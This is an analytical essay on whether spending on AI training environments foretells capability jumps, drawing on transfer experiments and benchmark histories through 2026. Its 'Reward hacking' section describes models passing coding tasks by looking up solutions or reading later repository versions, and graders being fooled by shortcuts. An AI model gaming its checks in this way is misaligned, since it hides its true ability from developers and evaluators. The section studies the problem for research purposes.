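Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, explained in August 2025 how Mechanize, their company, arrived at its figure of $2,400 in computing per task:

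500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 uses of the task = $2,400

Erdil and colleagues used the price customers paid for the output of xAI's model Grok 4, reasoning that a developer could have sold the same computing to customers. The group size of 64 comes from the training of DeepSeek-R1. Rollouts on advanced tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens at the time, and Erdil and colleagues expected them to reach 500,000 within a year. At 100,000 tokens per rollout, the cost was $96 per run, or $480 over five uses.

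Two weeks later, Ryan Greenblatt estimated $10 to $1,000 per hard software task in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). Greenblatt assumed 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each, but was unsure of the exact numbers. The two estimates differ mainly in the price of a rollout, which is $7.50 in Mechanize's calculation.

Reflection's run made over 100 million attempts at nearly one million tasks, or about 100 attempts per task. One reader commented under Redwood Research's article that the range was too low by a factor of 10 to 100, because a run might consist of 100 rounds with 100 rollouts each, but this assumes that the same task comes up in every round. Reflection's run would have cost $10 million to $100 million at Greenblatt's price per rollout and $750 million at Mechanize's. The higher total is hard to believe for a single four-week run, so Mechanize's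 figure is probably better read as the cost of very long tasks at retail prices.

Both estimates suggest that developers should be willing to spend heavily on environments, because the computing used to train on them is expensive. Greenblatt thinks it reasonable to spend about as much on an environment as on that computing, to within a factor of ten. Erdil and colleagues compare using cheap tasks to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. They have an interest in the argument, since their company, Mechanize, sells carefully built tasks, but the arithmetic supports them. If a developer trains on 10,000 tasks with $2,400 of computing each, and a tenth of the tasks are broken, it wastes $2.4 million. It could have spent up to $240 more per task on checks that would have caught the faults and been no worse off.

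Tasks are also wasted when there isn't enough computing to train on them. That developer has a computing budget of $24 million. If it buys 20,000 tasks instead, it has to leave half of them unused or halve the rollouts on each. For a task with a pass rate of 1%, cutting the rollouts from 64 to 32 lowers the chance of at least one success from 47% to 28%. A rise in spending on environments is therefore more likely to lead to a capability jump when the developer's computing is also growing.

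### How much ability does extra computing buy?

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that raising a model's score on AIME from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much computing for reinforcement learning. Letting the model think longer produces the same gain with about 100 times as much computing per answer. Ord estimated that an improvement as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take roughly a million times as much computing for reinforcement learning.

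Developers could afford such increases at first because reinforcement learning was a small part of the total cost. A tenfold increase raises the total bill by about 9% if reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as the training before it, but multiplies the bill by 5.5 if the two cost the same. A chart from xAI suggested that the two costs were equal for Grok 4 in July 2025, and Ord thought that the next tenfold increase would probably be the last cheap one. Models have kept improving since then, but their scores don't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

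Ord's estimate relies on OpenAI's published charts of o1 and its successor o3, which cover one mathematics competition and in o1's case have no numbers on the computing axis. Later experiments give a more detailed picture. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and found that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

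score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ computing)^B)

The midpoint is the amount of computing that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B equal to 1, it scores 24% with a tenth of the computing at the midpoint. Ten times as much computing raises the score to 40%. Another tenfold increase raises it to 56%, and the one after that adds less than four points.

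Khatri and colleagues fitted such a curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours and predicted the second half closely. They also found that the ceiling depends on the training method. In one case, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. But to get a stable fit, they usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours of training. The curves are therefore better at predicting how a run will continue than when a model will start improving quickly.

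A stronger base model can also reach the same capability with less reinforcement learning. In the same experiments, a larger model used a sixth as much to match and then surpass a smaller one, according to later revisions of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

Predictions are less reliable outside the training domain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves to two training runs, then extended them to nearly twice the compute. Scores in mathematics, the main subject of training, stayed close to the curves, while scores in coding and planning strayed further from them. One run kept gaining steadily with each doubling of compute, but the other, which had some coding problems in its training mix, began to level off.

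Ord's figures show what happens when developers keep adding computing to this training in mathematics, one of the first domains to receive it. A domain with few tasks so far may have used so little computing that a tenfold increase would cost little. If so, a surge of investment could produce a jump in accounting, for example, even after returns in mathematics have shrunk.

### New abilities or latent ones?

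Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that it mostly makes models more reliable at what they could already do. The paper uses a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version at 128 attempts.

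Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems it rarely solved. For 24 of the problems, at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest counterexample. The researchers adapted an old computer game, Manufactoria, into programming puzzles with a syntax that no model could have seen before. On one family of puzzles, a small model from Alibaba failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary GRPO made no progress, as the threshold calculation would suggest. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This helped for about 100 rounds, but complete solutions remained extremely rare. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model's success rate stayed below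 1% for about 450 rounds and then rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved the whole family.

These results are compatible. Yue and colleagues studied models trained with the usual method, which can't learn from a problem that no attempt solves. Sun and colleagues' model could learn from partial credit, so it probably had parts of the skill from the start. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that the problems that most require new reasoning give ordinary training no signal. To address this, it proposes ordering the training problems into a curriculum.

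Newer studies find both effects. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, reinforcement learning on easy puzzles mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also made correct moves with an initial probability below 5% more likely, but it reinforced some wrong moves too. Cheng and colleagues compared the methods a model used before and after training in mathematics. The trained model used an average of 2.66 methods per question, down from 3.24, yet 12.7% of its answers followed a method that none of the base model's 16 attempts had used. On one programming question, for instance, the base model compared all pairs of positions every time, while the trained model usually chose a faster search. But 16 attempts are too few to show that a method is new, because a method that the base model uses 3% of the time would be missing from all 16 about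 60% of the time.

Drawing out a model's latent ability can look to users just like a jump in capability. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but it is little use to anyone who needs the answer the first time. The effect is larger in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task without error in 12% of attempts. Raising its accuracy to 99% per step increases that to 82%.

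The two views imply different warning times. If training mainly draws out abilities the base model already has, a jump can follow soon after suitable tasks arrive, but a developer could estimate its maximum size beforehand by sampling that model hundreds of times. If training can create abilities, that test would miss some of the largest jumps. Performance could also show no visible progress for a long time and then rise suddenly, as in the Manufactoria experiment. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives the same pattern mathematically for training that mixes short tasks with much longer ones. During such a plateau, neither spending nor scores would show how close the jump was.

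### Reward hacking

A rising score shows growing ability only if the grader accepts only attempts that solve the task. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". In coding tasks, models have looked up the solution or read later versions of the repository that already contain the fix. Interviewees consistently called robustness against such tricks the most important quality of an environment. Making an environment robust takes many rounds of revision, even though models have become less prone to reward hacking over the past year.

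Hard tasks are the most vulnerable to shortcuts that fool the grader. Suppose a model finds a genuine solution in 0.1% of its attempts and a shortcut in 1%. Ten of every eleven passing attempts then use the shortcut, and GRPO gives them the same credit as the genuine one. The pass rate may climb to 90% while the model learns almost nothing about how to do the task. A shortcut can also hide that a task is still too hard, because the group now contains passing attempts and the filter no longer discards it.

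Graders also reject some correct work. A test may require a function with a particular name and fail a correct repair that uses another. Training then discourages good work, and the environment produces less ability than its price would suggest. To reduce this problem, Badertdinov and colleagues added the required names and formats to each task in the second version of their dataset.

Reward hacking can also create a false jump on a benchmark if the benchmark's grader has the same weakness as the training grader. A developer can detect this by reading a sample of the passing attempts, but an outsider who sees only the final score can't.

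## Does training in one domain raise ability in others?

How well spending on a domain predicts a jump in that domain depends on transfer, the improvement in one domain from training in another. Suppose a developer buys three batches of coding tasks and one of accounting tasks, and each batch raises ability in its own field by 10 points. Without transfer, coding improves by 30 points and accounting by 10, in line with the spending. If each batch also raises the other field by 5 points, coding improves by 35 and accounting by 25. If each batch raises both fields by 10 points, both improve by 40, and a forecaster would need to know only the total number of batches.

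With more domains, the same calculation becomes a sum:

improvement in domain j = sum over every domain i of (training in i × transfer from i to j)

Real gains don't add up this neatly, partly because returns diminish. The transfer values form a transfer matrix, with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. A forecaster who knew the matrix could use spending data even if transfer were strong. Researchers have started to measure such matrices, mostly with small models.

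### Training on one subject at a time

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. In the simulation problems, a model must work out what a program will output, or what input it received, without running it. The researchers took 3,000 problems from each domain, trained separate copies of two Alibaba models (7 billion and 32 billion parameters) on each set, and tested every copy in all six domains.

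Models improved readily at mathematics, code and science even when they had trained in other domains, but they improved at logic, simulation and tables mainly when they had trained in that same domain. The researchers attribute this to the base models having already read a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so that almost any practice could draw that knowledge out. The models had less knowledge of the other three domains and had to learn more.

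In finished models, the gains from training in one domain can be narrow. The 7-billion-parameter version of Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained mainly on mathematics, scored 1% on logic-grid puzzles. A model that a different team trained from the same base on all six domains scored 39%. The 32-billion-parameter version of Open-Reasoner-Zero beat its six-domain counterpart on the AIME mathematics competition, 47.5% to 34.9%, but scored below 1% on the puzzles.

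Training in one domain can also lower ability in another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on each of three selections of mathematics problems. Average coding scores fell for all six resulting models, by 2 to 38 points. The largest loss came from training only on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. After training on competition mathematics, the base version's score rose from 70% to 82% on one coding test but fell from 65% to 39% on another.

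The same mathematics practice raised the base version's average on logic puzzles from 9% to 24%. Most of that gain came from one test, on which its score rose from 0.3% to 21%. Coding practice raised the score on that test to 31%. But the instruction-tuned version, which had already learned to follow requests, scored 31.5% on it before any of this training. The base version could probably solve many of the puzzles from the start but had trouble giving its answers in the required form. The instruction-tuned version therefore gives a fairer measure of the effect of training, and mathematics practice raised its puzzle average from 21% to 27%.

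*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the largest transfer results. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model using the Reasoning Gym library, which has more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised the model's algebra score from 24% to 53% and its geometry score from 1% to 23%. Training on games raised its algebra score by 22 points, even though its progress on the games soon stalled. However, training on either algebra or games lowered its score by about two points on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles in text form.

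However, these results may depend on the choice of model. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on generated mathematics tasks, Alibaba's Qwen gained 9.7 points on an established mathematics benchmark and Meta's Llama gained 1.1. Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even random rewards improved Qwen's mathematics, though the effect was much weaker in other model families. Most transfer experiments use Qwen, so some of the apparent transfer into mathematics may be ability that Qwen already had and that nearly any training would have brought out.

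### Domains that help others

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how training on each of the same six kinds of problem changed scores on all six, using smaller models and 1,000 training problems of each kind. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for training on mathematics.

The paper also estimates transfer while training is under way. Each training step moves the model's weights in the direction that most improves the current domain. For a small step, the effect on another domain is approximately:

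reduction in error on domain j ≈ step size × (gradient of domain i · gradient of domain j)

A domain's gradient is the list of weight changes that matter for it, and the dot product multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Practice in one domain helps another if their gradients agree, does nothing if they are unrelated, and does harm if they conflict. The gradients for mathematics and coding agreed only weakly with those for the other domains and often conflicted with them, while the gradient for tables agreed with those for simulation, science and logic. When Yang and colleagues then favoured the domains that seemed to help the rest, the smaller model averaged 33.9% over 14 benchmarks, compared with 31.8% when they chose domains at random.

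They suspect that training on mathematics and coding does little for other abilities because base models have already seen so much of both. The founder of one environment company similarly told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Combined with the results of Cheng, Hao and colleagues, this suggests that training in other domains improves mathematics more than training in mathematics improves them. If so, mathematical ability could jump without new spending on mathematics environments, and a surge in that spending would be weak evidence of coming gains in other fields.

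Simulation gained little from training in other domains in the first matrix, but a lot from training on tables in the second. Yang and colleagues used a weaker model, which began at about 15% on two of the three simulation tests, so it may have had more basic skills left to learn from any kind of training. Tables and simulation may also share a skill, since both require keeping track of many values.

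Transfer between checkable and open-ended work is also stronger in one direction than the other. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts in each run. One run used mathematics problems, and a program compared the answers with the correct ones. Another used ordinary conversation requests, and a second model, trained on human preferences, scored the replies.

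| Test | Before training | After mathematics | After conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME (harder mathematics) | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved conversation much less. More checkable questions didn't close this gap, as a model trained on 230,000 of them from many subjects scored only 30.3% on the conversation test. Most of the mathematics gains came within the first 1,000 prompts, while conversation kept improving with more, which fits the idea that training brought out mathematical ability the model already had. Better formatting explains little of the mathematics gain, since the share of MATH500 answers with reasoning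 errors fell from about 27% to 20%.

A purchase of checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model will improve at giving advice or writing.

### From office work to coding

Agents take dozens of actions to complete one task, so experiments in which a model gives a single answer may be a poor guide to how agents learn. Some of the largest agent experiments come from Surge AI, a vendor that benefits if customers believe its tasks teach general skills.

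*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 122 billion parameters on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and other office tools. Some tasks used a command line, but none was a software engineering task. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 357 billion parameters on 1,000 tasks at a fictional computer-parts shop, where it looked up orders and answered customers. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) trained a model with a trillion parameters on 1,700 coding tasks.

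| Training | Test | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | New tasks from the same collection | 17.5 |
| Office work | Toolathlon (long tasks across many applications) | 9.6 |
| Office work | SWE-Bench Pro (difficult repository problems) | 5.8 |
| Office work | Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 2.8 |
| Customer support | New tasks at the same shop | 11.4 |
| Customer support | τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 7.4 |
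| Customer support | Toolathlon | 6.8 |
| Coding | SWE-Bench Pro | 4.7 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 14.6 |

In the first two experiments, the gains were largest on tasks like those in training, though points on different benchmarks are only roughly comparable. The model trained on office tasks gained a third as many points on SWE-Bench Pro as it did on new office tasks, and it still failed about three-quarters of the coding problems.

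The office training seems to have changed how the model worked. On 731 coding problems, it ran a formal test in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that the training carried over to coding because long tasks in any field require an agent to keep track of its goal and check its results. Someone reviewing a company's software subscriptions, for example, has to remember that a cheap, rarely used tool may support an important one.

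Some of the model's new habits may have come from an earlier stage of training rather than from reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Surge did not test the two stages separately, and it carried out only one full run.

The coding experiment tested transfer only within coding, where the model improved on all six outside benchmarks. On one that requires building complete software systems, it solved five of 20 tasks, up from one, although its training had included no tasks that long. Scores on a new coding benchmark could therefore jump even if no developer had bought tasks of that type.

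Developers' own reports conflict on whether coding practice helps agents in other work. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training on more than 100,000 coding tasks and reports gains in other agent work, mathematics and general reasoning. The training also included general tool use, which may account for some of those gains. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on code and search alone did not improve scores on three tool-use benchmarks, while training on artificially generated agent tasks improved all three. Neither result shows whether a coding agent gets better at operating software through its screen, which is what many computer-use environments teach.

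An environment's complexity may predict transfer better than its subject does. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four simulated environments and tested it in the other three. In preliminary runs, scores in the unfamiliar environments fell as training went on. Transfer was better from environments that gave the model more information to process and required more complicated plans. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, helped more in a simulated science laboratory than training on household chores did, although the chores look much more like laboratory work.

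Four worlds are too few to establish a general rule, but Liu and colleagues also tested part of the explanation directly by adding irrelevant details to what the model saw during training, without changing the tasks. Transfer improved. A cluttered, demanding finance environment might therefore improve a model's legal work more than a simple legal environment would.

### Where spending should be most informative

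If Cheng, Hao and colleagues are right about why some domains need their own training, spending on environments should best predict capability jumps in fields that are scarce in base models' training data. It should be least predictive for abilities close to coding, because that data includes so much code and training in other domains can improve how models use it. Cybersecurity ability relies heavily on coding skill, so it could then jump without much spending on cybersecurity environments.

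The deciding factor is probably how much text records the work itself rather than just discussing the subject. Medical textbooks are plentiful, for instance, but there are few public records of how doctors choose treatments or how companies do their accounting internally. A surge of spending on environments for such work should therefore be a better signal of a capability jump than an equal surge for coding.

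The evidence supports this only in part. The logic puzzles fit well, since models with extensive mathematics training could hardly solve them. Coding also improved with training on office tasks and, in Yin and colleagues' experiments, with training on both mathematics and conversation. The transfer from tables to simulation and the coding losses that Li and colleagues found fit less well. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also inferred what was in the base models' training data without measuring it. A safer prediction is that spending is most informative in fields that have little written about them and are unlike anything else the model is being trained on.

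Transfer between domains also depends on the difficulty of the test. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that training in other domains readily improved results on easier mathematics and coding tests, but helped much less on AIME and a harder coding benchmark. The same pattern appears in Yin and colleagues' results, where conversation practice produced 93% of the gain that mathematics practice did on MATH500 but only 61% on AIME. The best models have little room left to improve on easy tests, so evaluators look for jumps on hard ones, where training in the tested domain matters more.

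Making the training problems harder can also reduce transfer. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model on a harder set of mathematics problems, its AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on an easy coding test fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. A developer that buys very difficult tasks for one field may therefore get gains that are more concentrated in that field.

It isn't clear how far these findings apply to the strongest commercial models. Apart from those in Surge's experiments and the two developers' reports, the models studied had between 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and most were trained on a few thousand problems. Commercial models have already trained in many domains, so they may have little left to gain from the easy transfer that comes from learning to follow instructions or check an answer. Spending on a single domain would then be more informative than the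 experiments suggest. But larger models may also carry over more of what they learn from one domain to another, which would make such spending less informative.

### Thousands of environments

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who work at the environment company Mechanize, accept that training on narrow tasks generalises poorly. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), they predicted that training models in thousands of diverse environments would solve the problem, and they compared this to the change that came with OpenAI's GPT-3. Developers had usually trained a language model separately for each task, but GPT-3 learned from so much varied text that it could pick up many tasks from a few examples.

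Barnett and colleagues measure the necessary scale by how long people would take to do the tasks. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Using 1,000 times as much computing, to match the amount developers use for initial training, would require about 6,000 years of tasks if the model reused them at the same rate. They round this to 10,000 years. They propose creating many of the tasks by having models rebuild existing software, since a program can check whether the copy behaves like the original.

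Nobody seems to have publicly tested the prediction at that scale. Reflection's run had nearly one million tasks. Even if each task would have taken a person ten hours, a generous guess, the total would be only about 1,100 years.

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, drew the opposite conclusion from the growth of the environment industry. Developers were paying to teach models to use a browser or build a financial model in Excel, while people don't need to practice every program they might use. Patel argued that most of this training would be pointless if developers expected their models to learn on the job soon.

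Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a particular kind of immune cell. A developer could train a model to do that, but each laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and the next small task would need training too. Patel concedes that for common skills, such as using a browser or a command line, it is more efficient to teach the skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it at work. But he thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company.

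The purchases don't show who is right. Barnett and colleagues would also expect developers to buy environments for one profession after another, because that would give a model the variety it needs. A developer might buy accounting tasks even if transfer is fairly strong, because accountants need more reliability than transfer alone provides. The spending shows that developers don't consider existing transfer good enough for the products they want to sell, which is a weaker claim than Patel's.

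A better test would leave one profession out of training and measure whether the model improves at it as the number of other environments grows. Cheng, Hao and colleagues made a very small comparison of this kind, using two benchmarks outside their six training domains. Their 7-billion-parameter model did worse on both than a model trained mostly on science and mathematics. Their 32-billion-parameter model did better than two models specialized in mathematics, though on one benchmark it led one of them by only 0.2 points. Because the comparison used six domains rather than thousands, it provides little evidence for or against the prediction.

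If the excluded profession did keep improving, spending on individual domains would become less informative as developers added environments. Forecasters would then do better to track the total number and variety of environments. These might predict a general acceleration, but not which profession would improve first.

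## Did jumps in mathematics, coding and office work follow investment?

Between 2024 and 2026, AI improved greatly at mathematics, software engineering, computer use and office work, and developers invested in training for all four. The investment seems to have come before most of the improvement, but outsiders usually learned of the investment too late for it to serve as a warning. The largest jump, in research mathematics, came months after a report that demand for mathematics tasks might be falling.

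Developers rarely disclose when they began investing in a domain. Lead times here therefore start on the date an outsider could first have known about the investment, because a forecaster could not have acted on it earlier.

### Competition mathematics

The first clear public sign of investment in mathematics was o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) reports that o1's largest gains were in domains where a program could check the answer. In July 2025, after a lead time of ten months, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

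According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. Its gains over 18 months therefore probably came from later training, not a better base model. The gains could still have several causes, because OpenAI increased the computing for reinforcement learning at the same time as it added tasks.

The ten months also overstate the value of the warning. OpenAI revealed its investment and the first results in the same release, so o1's own improvement came without notice. Some of the relevant investment was outside mathematics. Kourabi and Patel describe OpenAI's Olympiad model as a version of GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from a family of coding models, and say that large amounts of both mathematics and code data helped it.

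### Software engineering

Coding has had the most sustained investment of the four domains, but a distinct jump in capability is hard to find. Published counts of training tasks have risen steeply. Golubev and colleagues trained on 7,249 tasks in 2025. DeepSeek used 24,667 tasks from GitHub for V3.2, according to Kourabi and Patel, and Xiaomi soon reported more than 100,000. By November 2026, Reflection had trained on nearly a million, though some of them may not have involved coding.

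These counts come from four organisations, so they don't show how fast any one developer increased its training. They are also published too late for forecasting, because a developer usually gives its task count in the technical report that introduces the finished model.

Purchases are not a much better guide, because developers can produce coding tasks automatically. In SWE-smith, a method that Kourabi and Patel describe, a language model installs a working repository and introduces bugs, for example by undoing past repairs. Each bug that makes an existing test fail can become a task. A developer with a large collection of code could create many more tasks this way without buying anything. Kourabi and Patel believe code has become valuable enough that buyers are acquiring failed start-ups for their private repositories.

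Scores rose quickly enough to saturate one benchmark after another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 87.6% of SWE-bench Verified and 64.3% of the harder SWE-Bench Pro, according to gentic.news' *Computer Use*. The second version of Terminal-Bench came out in November 2025, and by April 2026 GPT-5.5 had scored 82.7% on it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The tests described in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* now include Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 harder tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues already called that version saturated in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (November 2026).

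Such short-lived tests can't establish the long-term trend that a jump would have to exceed. The research group METR has a longer-running measure, the length of the coding tasks that models can complete. That length was doubling about every seven months when Patel and Kourabi cited it in June 2025. Investment was growing for at least part of the period measured, so the trend already includes some of its effect. The coding record supports the claim that heavily funded domains improve, but it doesn't show that a surge in spending pushed progress in coding above its earlier trend.

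### Computer use

Computer use has a more continuous record in the OSWorld benchmark, where an agent completes tasks in real desktop programs and a script checks the resulting state of the machine. People complete 72.36% of the 369 tasks, and the best early model completed 12.24%, according to Steel.dev. XLANG Lab fixed more than 300 faults in the benchmark in July 2025 and relaunched it as OSWorld-Verified, so older scores are not strictly comparable with newer ones.

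Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results, including scores for three successive Claude models from Anthropic, each tested with limits of 15, 50 and 100 steps per task. AI Impacts' method can convert these scores into months ahead of trend, using the pace of improvement between the first two models as the old trend.

| Step limit | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Months ahead of trend |
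|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 27.1% | 31.2% | 42.9% | 3.3 |
| 50 | 35.8% | 43.9% | 58.1% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 35.6% | 41.4% | 62.9% | 5.7 |

With a limit of 100 steps, the score rose by 5.8 points in the 84 days between the first two versions. At that pace, the next 21.5 points would have taken 311 days. They took 138, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached its score 173 days ahead of trend. With a limit of 50 steps, the same model was almost exactly on trend. Two models are a weak basis for a trend, and whether there was a jump depends on the step limit. If there was a jump, the faster pace didn't last. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in March 2026, a gain of about two points a month, close to the rate before Claude Sonnet 4.5.

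Reports of purchases gave no warning of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Information's article on Anthropic's discussions of billion-dollar spending appeared in the same month as the model. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites for ChatGPT Agent. The agent had been available since July 2025, so OpenAI had presumably bought some of the copies at least six months before that report.

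Specialised models were a slightly earlier sign. Models that OpenAI and ByteDance had built for computer use appeared in the verified results of 28 July 2025, two months before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released.

The signal looks somewhat better for OpenAI's own models. Its specialised computer-use model scored 31.3% in July 2025, and GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% in March 2026, by OpenAI's measurement. The report on website copies came two months before GPT-5.4, but much of the rise may have happened before the report.

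The evidence that specialised training works is stronger than the evidence that outsiders can predict its results. In April 2026, H Company's Holo3, a specialised model with 35 billion parameters, scored 80.4%. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a far larger general model, scored 73.1% in a test on the same day.

By August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 86.0% on this benchmark, which left little room for further jumps. The benchmark's successor, OSWorld 2.0, came out in June, according to the official *OSWorld* page. Its 108 new tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored within a point of each other on the old benchmark. On the new one they earned 46.7% and 20.3% of the available marks, though with different tool settings, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). A forecaster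 who relied on the old benchmark would have missed this difference.

### Documents and spreadsheets

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers office work in 44 occupations, with tasks such as preparing a tax return or making slides for a resort. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of tasks on which they prefer the model's work or call a tie. According to Kourabi and Patel, GPT-5.2 had the best score in January 2026, at about 71%. OpenAI reports 83.0% for GPT-5.4, released in March, and 84.9% for GPT-5.5, released in April.

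The clearest early sign of investment in office-work environments also dates from January 2026, when a report by Barber and Denain identified office workflows as a major growth area. The 12-point gain with GPT-5.4 followed about two months later. That was probably too little time for developers to order, receive and train on new tasks, so most of the relevant investment must have come before the report.

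Kourabi and Patel go further and attribute companies' advertised improvements in making slides and spreadsheets directly to additional reinforcement learning. They know the market well, but they cite no experiment or internal document to support this.

It isn't clear whether the 12 points were a jump, because GDPval has no trend from before the investment became public. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) gives the benchmark's release date as 25 September 2025, the same month that The Information's report on Anthropic's plans appeared.

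Later results are hard to connect to these. OpenAI published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes reported in October 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a version in which models compete against one another and receive chess-style ratings. Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, has a rating of 1866, and Claude Opus 5, from July, has 1730. By the usual formula for such ratings, the newer model would win about 69% of comparisons with the older one:

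1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−136/400)) = 0.69

The best models from Meta and Moonshot score within the margin of error of Claude Opus 5.5. This could be because several developers bought similar office tasks, but a general improvement in their models could also explain it.

Stricter grading gives much lower scores. GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 33.2% of the tasks in GDP.pdf, a test of work with long professional documents, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Each document has about 13 criteria, so a model that met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 13 only about a third of the time. Surge AI, which sells training environments, created the test and has a commercial interest in showing that models still need training.

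### Research mathematics

Mathematics fits the hypothesis least well. In January 2026, an interviewee told Barber and Denain that "math might be shrinking" as a source of demand for tasks. At about that time, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt still considered an Olympiad gold medal a good baseline for what AI could do.

By July, AI had independently made significant contributions to mathematical research, including on the unit distance problem, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). Results then came faster. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* lists two old conjectures refuted in the last ten days of July and ten more results from OpenAI on 1 August. Finding those ten results took about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's public prices.

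In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. The model had fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

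By djbinder's count, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were solved within six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. At the average pace of those years, solving that many would have taken more than 34 years, so this jump was over 33 years ahead of trend by AI Impacts' method.

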